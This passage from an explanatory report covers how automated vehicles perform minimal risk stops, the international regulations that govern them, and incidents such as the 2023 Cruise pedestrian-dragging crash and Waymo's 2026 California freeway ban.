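ISO also separates the MRM from collision avoidance and from the failure mitigation strategy. Collision avoidance runs in parallel, so a car slowing gently towards the shoulder can still brake hard for a pedestrian. The failure mitigation strategy is the vehicle's separate function for stopping in its path when a Level 3 user does not respond or when the driving system is too badly damaged to perform an MRM.

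In the standard's example state diagram, the driving system starts out active, either operating normally or performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. When the car stops, it is in the minimal risk condition, and a standstill function keeps it there. It can then enter a longer-term standstill, or a person can drive it away. The standard also has a test for a person taking over during the manoeuvre.

ISO sorts the manoeuvres by how much steering they need:

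| Type | What the car controls | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1, straight stop | speed only | wherever its path takes it |
| 2, in-lane stop | speed and steering | in the lane it was using |
| 3, road-shoulder stop | speed and steering | on the shoulder |

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, an early proposal for the standard, had five types of manoeuvre, with separate types for stopping in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane. The published version groups the manoeuvres into traffic-lane stops and shoulder stops.

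Stopping in a straight line is reasonable at low speed but can be dangerous at high speed. If a car drives straight on through a bend of radius R, it is about x²/(2R) off its line after x metres. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, it crosses a lane marking 0.8 m away after 40 m. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h, it needs 163 m to stop and ends up 13 m off its line, either off the road or across several lanes. At the same braking rate from 50 km/h, it stops in 24 m and ends up about 30 cm off its line.

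ISO's framework also covers switching from one type of stop to another midway. A car heading for the shoulder might lose the radar that covers the lane beside it and have to stop in its own lane instead. A car that has begun to brake in its lane might find a gap in the traffic and reach the shoulder. Without such changes, the planner would have to choose the place at the start, when it has the least information about the traffic ahead.

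The standard does not cover how a driving system detects its own failures or decides to start an MRM. ISO explains that many different cases can lead to an MRM and that the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. The minimum requirements and tests in Part 1 cover only the straight stop and the in-lane stop, which normally leave the car in traffic. Part 2 covers the shoulder stop. ISO's project entry for Part 2, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving*, shows that the committee registered it on 9 August 2024. Part 2 was still in development in November 2025.

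### Why regulators chose 4 m/s²

The law is most specific about braking. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, a vehicle begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded to a takeover request within ten seconds, and must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, uses the same figure but permits harder braking after a severe failure.

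A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) stops in 36.1 / 4 = 9 seconds and covers 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 m. It could brake almost twice as hard on a dry road, but the driver behind would have to do the same. In the table, that driver follows one second behind at the same speed and starts to brake after 1.5 seconds.

| Deceleration of the automated car | Time to stop | Distance | Deceleration the driver behind needs |
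|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 18 s | 326 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 4 m/s² | 9 s | 163 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 7 m/s² | 5 s | 93 m | 8.7 m/s² |

At 4 m/s², an attentive driver can avoid a collision even at this short distance. At 7 m/s², the driver needs nearly all the grip of good tyres on a dry road and will probably hit the car in rain. The limit makes sense for an MRM because the car usually gains little by stopping a few seconds sooner, unlike in an emergency with an obstacle ahead.

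A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h stops in about nine seconds, which may be too short a time to get out of the traffic. If moving over one lane takes five seconds, a car in the lane furthest from the shoulder on a three-lane motorway needs 15 seconds to reach the shoulder, so it would stop in a traffic lane. To reach the shoulder, it has to brake at 2.4 m/s² or less, or hold its speed first and brake later. A car crossing lanes at 40 km/h among vehicles doing 130 km/h is a hazard, so it is usually better to keep up some speed until the car reaches the shoulder.

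### The European Union's "safest possible place"

Regulation 2022/1426 applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to automated valet parking. The Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The original text requires the vehicle to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents it from driving, and to aim to do so after a crash. The vehicle must stop in the "safest possible place", taking into account the surrounding traffic and the road, and signal what it is doing, for example with its hazard lights.

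The word "possible" leaves Smith's question open, since it could mean possible for this driving system or possible for any competent driver in the same car. The second reading is stricter, and one clause perhaps favours it. If a failure affects the brakes or steering, the European Commission tells the manufacturer to allow for their remaining performance during the manoeuvre, but it makes no similar allowance for a driving system that was never able to change lanes after a fault.

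Once the vehicle has stopped after an MRM, the regulation also allows an operator, on board or elsewhere, to ask the driving system to move it to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. This is a good way to clear an entrance or a crossing in a car park or on a quiet street. It is much less attractive on a motorway, because a car at 6 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover 60 m, and in that time a vehicle at 130 km/h travels 1.3 km.

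### The United Nations' "mitigated risk condition"

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in that agreement should start its own process to adopt all or part of a global regulation, but may decline if it gives its reason in writing.

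Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. This is longer than the month or so expected for the new framework in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", also abbreviated MRC. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes a draft amendment to the global regulation that, in an annex, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and confirms a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal", because stopping in a motorway lane reduces the risk of driving with a fault but leaves a risk that few people would call minimal.

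The accompanying guidance is very open about where a vehicle may stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of the proposed wording, explains that the regulations set out when a vehicle must reach an MRC, but not how, and not what the end state should be. The guidance expects a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Its examples of end states are:

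- stopping in the lane
- stopping on the shoulder
- leaving the highway
- driving to the nearest parking spot

The non-binding guidance lists all four as possible examples, without an order of preference, and the right process depends on the situation and what the system can do. The UN working party on automated vehicles reviewed the guidance in September 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption by the World Forum.

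The experts drafting it could not settle whether vehicles that rely on a person as fallback should meet different standards from vehicles that don't. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place after leaving their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they are designed to drive in. Four days later, a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) recommended dropping an explanation of how the two kinds would handle the fallback, because the group had not fully explored the differences.

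### China's order of preference

China supported the UN rules but has written more detailed ones of its own. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 covers Levels 3 and 4. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, and existing vehicle types have until July 2028 to comply.

According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 vehicle must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

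This is close to Smith's expected MRC. A manufacturer cannot justify a lane stop on the grounds that its software can't change lanes, because the software is required to be able to. The exception for severe failures is also important, because a car that has lost most of its sensors could do more harm driving to the roadside than stopping at once. But someone still has to judge when a failure is severe.

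### How dangerous the stopping places are

Some motorways in England have a continuous hard shoulder. On others, the road operator, National Highways, has turned the shoulder into a traffic lane and provides emergency areas at intervals, which are lay-bys set back from the traffic. A car that breaks down between two emergency areas may have to stop in a live lane.

Crashes per stop are a better measure of how safe a stopping place is than total crashes, because drivers stop on shoulders far more often than in live lanes. If 1,000 cars stop on a shoulder and 3 get hit, while 50 stop in a lane and 1 gets hit, the shoulder has three times as many crashes. But the risk per stop is 0.3% on the shoulder and 2% in the lane, nearly seven times as high. Risk also increases with the length of the stop, so a driver who stops on the shoulder for two minutes to check a tyre faces less danger than a family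 that waits there for an hour.

A driverless car may also change these risks. It can switch on its hazard lights at once and report its position, which some human drivers fail to do. But a car with nobody in it cannot put out a warning triangle or get a push to the side of the road.

### A lane stop now or a shoulder later

BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) is a guide to choosing where a vehicle stops. It combines the manoeuvre, the stopping place and the event that triggered them into a single "minimal risk event". The designer sorts manoeuvres and stopping places into risk categories, then looks for the combination with the lowest overall risk. The trigger matters because it determines which manoeuvres are still safe. For example, a car with a flat battery warning can drive normally to the next exit, but one with a failing lidar cannot.

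In this illustrative example, a car is in the lane next to the hard shoulder when some of its sensors begin to fail. A bridge interrupts the shoulder for the next 600 m. The car has slowed to 72 km/h, so it needs 30 seconds to get past the bridge, and an emergency area is two minutes away. A recovery crew will take 20 minutes to arrive. The risks are:

- **Driving on:** 5 serious crashes per million for each second with failing sensors.
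- **Leaving the lane:** 100 per million, because the car may not detect something on the shoulder.
- **Standing in the lane:** 50 per million for each minute. This would be the rate if 25 vehicles a minute used the lane and one driver in 500,000 failed to avoid the car.
- **Standing elsewhere:** 2 per million for each minute on the shoulder, and 0.5 in the emergency area.

| Where the car stops | Driving there | Leaving the lane | Standing for 20 minutes | Total per million |
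|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane, at once | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hard shoulder | 150 | 100 | 40 | 290 |
| Emergency area | 600 | 100 | 10 | 710 |

The car should drive to the shoulder and stop there. The emergency area is the safest place to stop, but the extra 90 seconds of driving to reach it would add far more risk than stopping there would avoid.

The better choice depends strongly on how well the sensors work. If they are so poor that each second of driving adds a risk of 50 per million, driving to the shoulder carries a total risk of 1,640 per million, and the car should stop in its lane. The two options are equally risky at about 29 per million for each second, but failing sensors also make it hard for the car to estimate this rate.

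The time until help arrives matters almost as much. If a crew could clear the car away after three minutes, the lane would come to 150 and the shoulder to 256, so the lane stop would be better. The shoulder is the better choice only if the car will stand for more than about five minutes. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Shanghai requires companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. Even if the staff cleared the car away at the 15-minute limit, the shoulder would be much safer, at 280 against 750.

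The car can also try for the shoulder and switch to stopping in its lane if it can't get there. If its sensors get much worse after 15 seconds and it then stops in the lane, the total is 75 + 1,000 = 1,075, slightly more than if it had stopped at once. Trying is therefore worthwhile unless the chance of having to give up is above about 90%. This assumes the car gives up while still in its lane. If it stops halfway across the marking, other drivers may find it harder to avoid than if it were fully in the lane or on the shoulder, so it should check that it can complete the move before it starts to leave the lane.

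Engineers can rank a car's stopping options before an emergency. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions to match the different ways a system can degrade. For example, an engineer could decide that a car with one failed camera may drive to the next exit, that a car without side sensors may use a shoulder directly beside it, and that a car without forward sensors must stop in its lane. Like a pilot's V1, this ranking lets people check the difficult comparison in advance.

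None of this helps if the car doesn't detect that something is wrong. The UK innovation centre Connected Places Catapult studied safe stopping in its SafeMRX project because it expects such evidence to be vital to any case for removing the safety driver from a test vehicle. Safety drivers step in when the car leaves its ODD, when a system fails and when the driving system makes an error in normal operation. An automatic safe stop can replace them in the first two situations, but the project did not cover errors in normal operation, such as the one in Tempe.

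### Whether "minimal" is good enough

A car that stops in the fast lane can meet J3016's definition if its driving system could do no better. Critics of the term object that a minimal risk may still be too high. In the example, a car that can reach the shoulder has a risk of 290 per million, and a car that can only stop in its lane has a risk of 1,000 per million. Both have achieved the lowest risk available to them, but the second is more than three times as dangerous. A manufacturer could cause this difference by leaving out a backup sensor.

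Regulators still have a good reason not to prescribe where a vehicle stops. The UK guide's backers faced the same problem, and Highways News' *CCAV and BSI issue new guidance on safe stopping of automated vehicles* explains that what counts as a safe place or a low-risk manoeuvre depends critically on the circumstances. A law that always required the shoulder would send a car that can barely sense its surroundings across two lanes of traffic, while always allowing cars to stop in the lane would let manufacturers skip the work of reaching the shoulder.

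How often a car has to stop also matters. A car that stops in its lane once every million hours has one serious crash per billion hours from these stops, while a car that pulls onto the shoulder every 100 hours has one about every 345,000 hours. A regulator that judged only the stopping place would prefer the second car, even though its stops cause serious crashes far more often.

It seems more sensible to limit the total risk and let the manufacturer show how it stays below the limit. The European Commission partly does this by defining unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. According to UN News, the UN rules similarly require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A company whose cars regularly stopped in their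 lane beside an empty shoulder would struggle to show this, because most human drivers with working brakes and steering would pull over.

To check such an argument after the cars are on the road, an authority has to know how often they stop and where, but the reporting rules are weak here. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting annex, pointed out that a manufacturer must report a failure to achieve an MRC, but not an MRC in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define. The manufacturer also doesn't have to report conflicts with other road users during the MRC. A fleet could therefore stop in the fast lane a hundred times without a reportable failure, unless one of those stops led to an event that the manufacturer had to report for another reason.

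The EU regulation requires the vehicle to record the time and its GPS position when it starts an MRM and when it reaches the MRC. This helps, but an ordinary GPS position can be wrong by several metres, about the width of a lane. Recording the type of stopping place would help an investigator more than adding another decimal place to the coordinates.

The UN group has at least recognised the problem. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, on open questions about how to define an MRC, how to assess its risk, and what duties follow it, including reporting. Seven parties, among them the United States, China and the European Union, have asked for a mandate to prepare amendments. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives January 2029 as the latest target for the final drafts, so vehicles may be sold under the first version for two years or more before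 the rules on where they stop become stricter.

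## Harm from stopping and from moving on public roads

Standards for stopping mostly don't cover what a vehicle should do after it stops. On public roads, some of the worst harm has occurred then, when a car moved again too soon or stayed in an ambulance's way. The most thoroughly documented case is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involving a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

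### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned after one of its cars hit a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes of the collision. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had pulled away side by side from a traffic light at 9:29 pm. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, possibly signalling to oncoming drivers. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

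| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −4.7 s | She pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
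| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it only checked whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had ordered braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to determine what had happened. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should have recognised the danger earlier, from a pedestrian stuck in the next lane or from the first collision. Braking when the Nissan hit her would have given the car two more seconds. Exponent concluded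 that the second collision may have been unavoidable even then, which seems inconsistent with its own calculation.

The dragging had a separate cause. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision detection subsystem either kept the car in place after a crash or made it pull over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact using the positions of tracked objects just beforehand. At that moment the relevant lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as being on the car's side. The car therefore tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have after a frontal impact.

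The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. As in Tempe, a second computer running the same software would have made the same decision.

The car reached 12 km/h during the pull-over. It stopped early only because the woman's body impeded it, causing a mismatch between the wheels that the software treated as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 m. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact.

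Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. It had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, so nobody could have intervened. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged this design. He recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if the car blocks the road. Before the car moves, the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist should be clear, including anyone who might be under it.

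California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. In November it recalled 950 driving systems to update their software. Cruise reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

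### Why a rule that was good on average failed

The pull-over rule had a sensible purpose, because many collisions in city traffic are minor and a car left standing in a lane can cause another one. Suppose the software classifies 1,000 collisions as side impacts, and in two of them somebody is under the car. Suppose also that dragging a person does 100 units of harm, that waiting 20 seconds in the lane for a remote worker to look does 1 unit, and that the worker always notices if someone is there.

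| Rule after an apparent side impact | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Always pull over at once | 200 |
| Always wait for a remote worker | 1,000 |
| Wait only if the car may have hit a person (50 cases, including the two) | 50 |

The third rule is better than both pulling over at once and always waiting. A designer who compared only those two would choose pulling over at once, because it is much better than always waiting. Cruise's software had the information to apply the third rule. After a collision, it treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, then used the estimated location of the impact to determine whether the car could move.

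That estimate was also least reliable when the danger was greatest. The car's body blocks the lidar's view of a person lying close in front of it, so the software was more likely to mistake a frontal impact for a side impact if the person was on the ground. Software tested mainly on collisions with upright pedestrians and other cars can score well on average and still fail in this situation.

Ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over five million. At those rates, the chance of driving five million miles without such a collision is between 61% and 95%, so the absence of one would have been only weak evidence that the rule was safe.

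### Stopped cars in the way of emergency crews

A car that waits in its lane because it may have hit something will sometimes block an ambulance. Tandon and colleagues compiled 11 publicly documented incidents from 2022 to 2026, and in seven of them a vehicle caused problems by stopping or hesitating. In 2023, around 10 robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over, as their safety response required, but partially blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In one of the listed incidents, a delivery robot held up a fire engine.

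The other four incidents mainly involve vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still or kept away. Driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and one drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop. Another, which police had stopped for driving at night without headlights, briefly moved forward after the officer walked away. In the fourth incident, which matches the Cruise crash, a car dragged a pedestrian underneath it after a human driver had hit them.

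The most recent entry is from Austin in 2026, after a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. A driverless car reportedly stalled in the middle of the road and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene, until responders steered the car away by hand. Tandon and colleagues rely on a local news report and do not say how long the delay lasted or whether it affected any patient.

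On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about what it called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency said such scenes are not rare "edge cases" and described the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning a weakness in the design rather than a malfunction. It told developers to focus their resources on a fix at once and said it would meet with them by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It threatened enforcement against developers that do not address significant safety concerns, but set no deadline for the cars to improve. NHTSA also reports in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has started to develop national performance standards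 for automated vehicles.

The public evidence is far from complete. NHTSA's letter includes neither the number of incidents nor any company names. Five of the 11 entries in Tandon and colleagues' table come from a single hearing, and the table omits how many miles the vehicles drove between incidents. Journalists are also more likely to report a car that blocks the response to a mass shooting than one that delays a fire engine by 40 seconds at a junction. These sources show that obstruction has happened repeatedly and in several ways, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming less common.

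Companies can also leave important facts out of their reports. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA and included it only in the third, a month after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, and attributed the failure to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other causes.

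### Cars that drive into closed lanes

A driverless car can also make the opposite mistake and keep driving where it should stop or stay out. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on I-280. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles found "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action and restrictions.

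The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The ban covers the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo pointed out that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Its cars had been using freeways in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was the second such halt in California in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

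The recall for closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions followed later in November. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo issued a second recall the same day, and that one of the two did not yet have a fix.

Making the cars stop more readily would not solve this problem. At 105 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 106 m to stop, and it then stands beside the cones in fast traffic. A five-second lane change would take about 145 m. The software therefore has to recognise the closure well before the car reaches it. If the software can't do so reliably, the car is left with only poor options at the last moment, so it makes sense to keep the car off the freeway until the software can. The ban does this by removing freeways from the cars' operational design domain. It also moves their trips to city streets, where speeds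 are lower but there are more pedestrians and cyclists.

### Moving again after a stop

Once a car has stopped, somebody has to decide whether it should stay there, rejoin traffic or move slowly to a better place. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that most research and regulation on safe stopping covers only the stop itself. They list nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might have to stop. Most are driving failures or limits of the operational design domain, as in ISO's standard, though they also count a lost radio connection and sudden ice as driving failures. They add a group for events the designers did not consider, including careless behaviour by the people on board.

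The reason for the stop determines what to check before the car moves. If heavy rain stopped it, the operator needs to know whether the rain has stopped and is unlikely to return during the rest of the trip. If a power supply failed, the operator needs to know whether the remaining one will last until the next exit. After a collision, someone has to find out where everybody is.

In Kröger and Brettin's account, this work usually falls to a remote intervention operator, who has to understand the fault, the traffic and the situation inside the car, possibly while looking after several other vehicles. Moving the car can make matters worse if the connection drops halfway or the faulty car swerves into the next lane. It may also confuse drivers who have become used to the car being stationary.

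An operator has a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway traffic lane, but may sensibly leave a car on the hard shoulder where it is, even if it can still drive. A car that pulls out from a standstill and accelerates at 2 m/s² takes 14 seconds to match traffic moving at 100 km/h. In that time it covers 193 m and the traffic behind it covers 386 m, so it needs a gap behind it of at least 193 m, or about seven seconds, unless it can build up speed on the shoulder first. Leaving the car on the shoulder avoids this danger only if a recovery truck takes it away. Otherwise it still has to pull out later, though perhaps in lighter traffic.

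Kröger and Brettin examined five of the reasons with scenario trees, drawn up in two sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. A tree starts with an event, such as the failure of the car's power supply, and follows a series of yes-or-no questions to different outcomes. The car could stop safely in most of the cases, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design, which suggests that outside monitoring is needed. Many branches ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. Because the trees contain no probabilities, they are more useful for finding situations that designers have overlooked than for deciding which option is safest.

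Rules vary on who decides whether a stopped automated vehicle may move again. The EU lets a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres always requires a person to be involved. In Germany, the operator reviews the manoeuvres the car proposes and approves one. In Switzerland, if the driving system can't move the car by itself, only a driver on the spot may do so.

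Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car whose fault nobody can clear, or one that has lost only part of its capability, such as a backup power supply. An operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk, which could also raise legal problems. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive in places where a minimal risk manoeuvre could force this choice, even if it can handle normal traffic there.

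Rules about leaving a minimal risk condition might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The Cruise car stopped briefly before it tried to reach such a condition, so it was arguably not leaving one when it moved. A compulsory self-check might not have helped either, because the software had misjudged the impact and could have approved its own decision. A more useful rule would require the car to stay still after possible contact with a person until someone had looked around it and, as far as the cameras allow, underneath. The rule would need an exception for places where staying is clearly more dangerous, such as a level crossing with a train approaching.

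### California's rules for emergency crews

California has also set time limits for companies to respond to emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has required operators of driverless cars to maintain a dedicated telephone line for these officials. Each car also needs a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter standing next to it can speak to a remote worker. Under the DMV's 2026 regulations, companies have 30 seconds to answer calls from first responders. When an emergency official sends a geofencing message, which marks out an area on a map, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

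Neither limit guarantees a clear road within that time. If a remote worker answers after 30 seconds, needs a minute to understand the problem and takes 20 seconds to get the car moving, the crew has waited 110 seconds, long enough for an ambulance at 50 km/h to cover 1.5 km. A geofencing message can work faster, since a dispatcher can send it while the crew is still on its way. But somebody has to remember to send it in the first minutes of an emergency, and a car already inside the area still has to find a way out without crossing the crew's path.

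When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no set fine. The main penalty is that the DMV can suspend or revoke the company's permit, or impose lesser restrictions, such as limits on the number of cars, their speed or where they may drive. These restrictions are easier to use than a full suspension because they don't shut down an entire service over one type of error. The freeway ban, for instance, left Waymo's service on city streets running.

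### Fewer injury crashes, but no count of blocked roads

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported the analysis in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles (an assumed figure), they would have had about 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have had about 194.

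A difference this large is strong evidence that the cars' ordinary driving causes less injury than human driving, although the analysis is the company's own. The analysis doesn't measure how often the cars block roads. If a stationary car delays an ambulance by three minutes, there is no crash to count, even if a patient dies because of the delay. The three cars that entered the construction closure would not have added to the count either, because nobody was hurt. The data also end in June, before the November incidents.

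A rough calculation shows how often Waymo's cars would have to block emergency vehicles for the harm to rival the benefit of fewer crashes. Suppose they blocked one emergency vehicle per million miles, or 270 in total. If one in ten of these was heading to a critically ill patient, and the delay raised that patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, the delays would cause about 1.4 additional deaths. Avoiding nearly 900 injury crashes would probably still outweigh this harm. With ten obstructions per million miles, there would be about 14 additional deaths, and the balance would be much less clear.

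Nobody has published the numbers needed to replace these assumptions. Human drivers also block ambulances, by double-parking or freezing at a junction, so a fair comparison would need to include how often they do so. Emergency dispatch systems typically record when a crew sets off and when it arrives. If crews also recorded which vehicle delayed them and for how long, cities could compare the delays caused by driverless cars with those caused by human drivers.

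## Handing control to a driver inside the vehicle

A person in the driver's seat can sometimes prevent a stop in traffic by taking over. In a Level 3 car, this is the planned fallback. When the car nears its limits, it issues a takeover request, which UN rules call a transition demand, to a person who may be reading or watching a film. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the system can no longer keep driving. It has to be long enough for people to take over, and how long they need depends on what counts as having taken over.

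### The steps of a takeover

Suppose someone is reading a message on their phone at 130 km/h when the car sounds a chime. To take over well, they have to:

1. notice the request and realise what it means
2. look up at the road
3. put down the phone and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals
4. understand the scene, including the speeds of nearby vehicles and the reason for the request
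5. choose a manoeuvre and carry it out smoothly

The steps overlap, but the driver's hands are usually ready well before the driver understands the scene. Reaching for a steering wheel is a practised movement that requires almost no knowledge of the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that the time to get physically ready changes little between scenarios, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes several glances. A driver who wants to change lanes, for example, has to watch the mirror long enough to judge how fast the car behind is approaching.

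Researchers often measure takeover time until the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. Others measure it until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. A driver can do any of these without having understood the scene, so a takeover time of three seconds does not mean that the driver has good control of the car after three seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of Level 2 driving on real roads, also notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe.

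*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) measured part of this delay on public roads in Gothenburg. Thirty Volvo employees sat in a car that appeared to drive itself at 70 or 80 km/h, while a person in the back seat drove it with concealed controls. The participants could use a phone or read a magazine. When a take-over request came, they had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel.

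At the moment of the request, 37% of the drivers' gazes were on the road. One second later only 8% were, because people had looked down at the instrument display, which showed the message and a countdown. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its level in ordinary driving, and practice over four requests did not shorten this time. The display's design probably caused some of the delay, so a spoken request or a display on the windscreen might reduce it. But most of these participants regularly used driver assistance, and drivers with less experience of it could well take longer.

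### How long drivers take

The largest collection of takeover times is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which reported 520 mean takeover times under different conditions. The average of these means was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies showed what made the difference:

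- Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average.
- A sound or vibration made people 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual request, though few studies tested this.
- People were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over.
- People with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer than those with a short one.

The effect of the time budget suggests that many drivers could respond faster but see no need to. They check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, which is sensible if there is time. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because several of the studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

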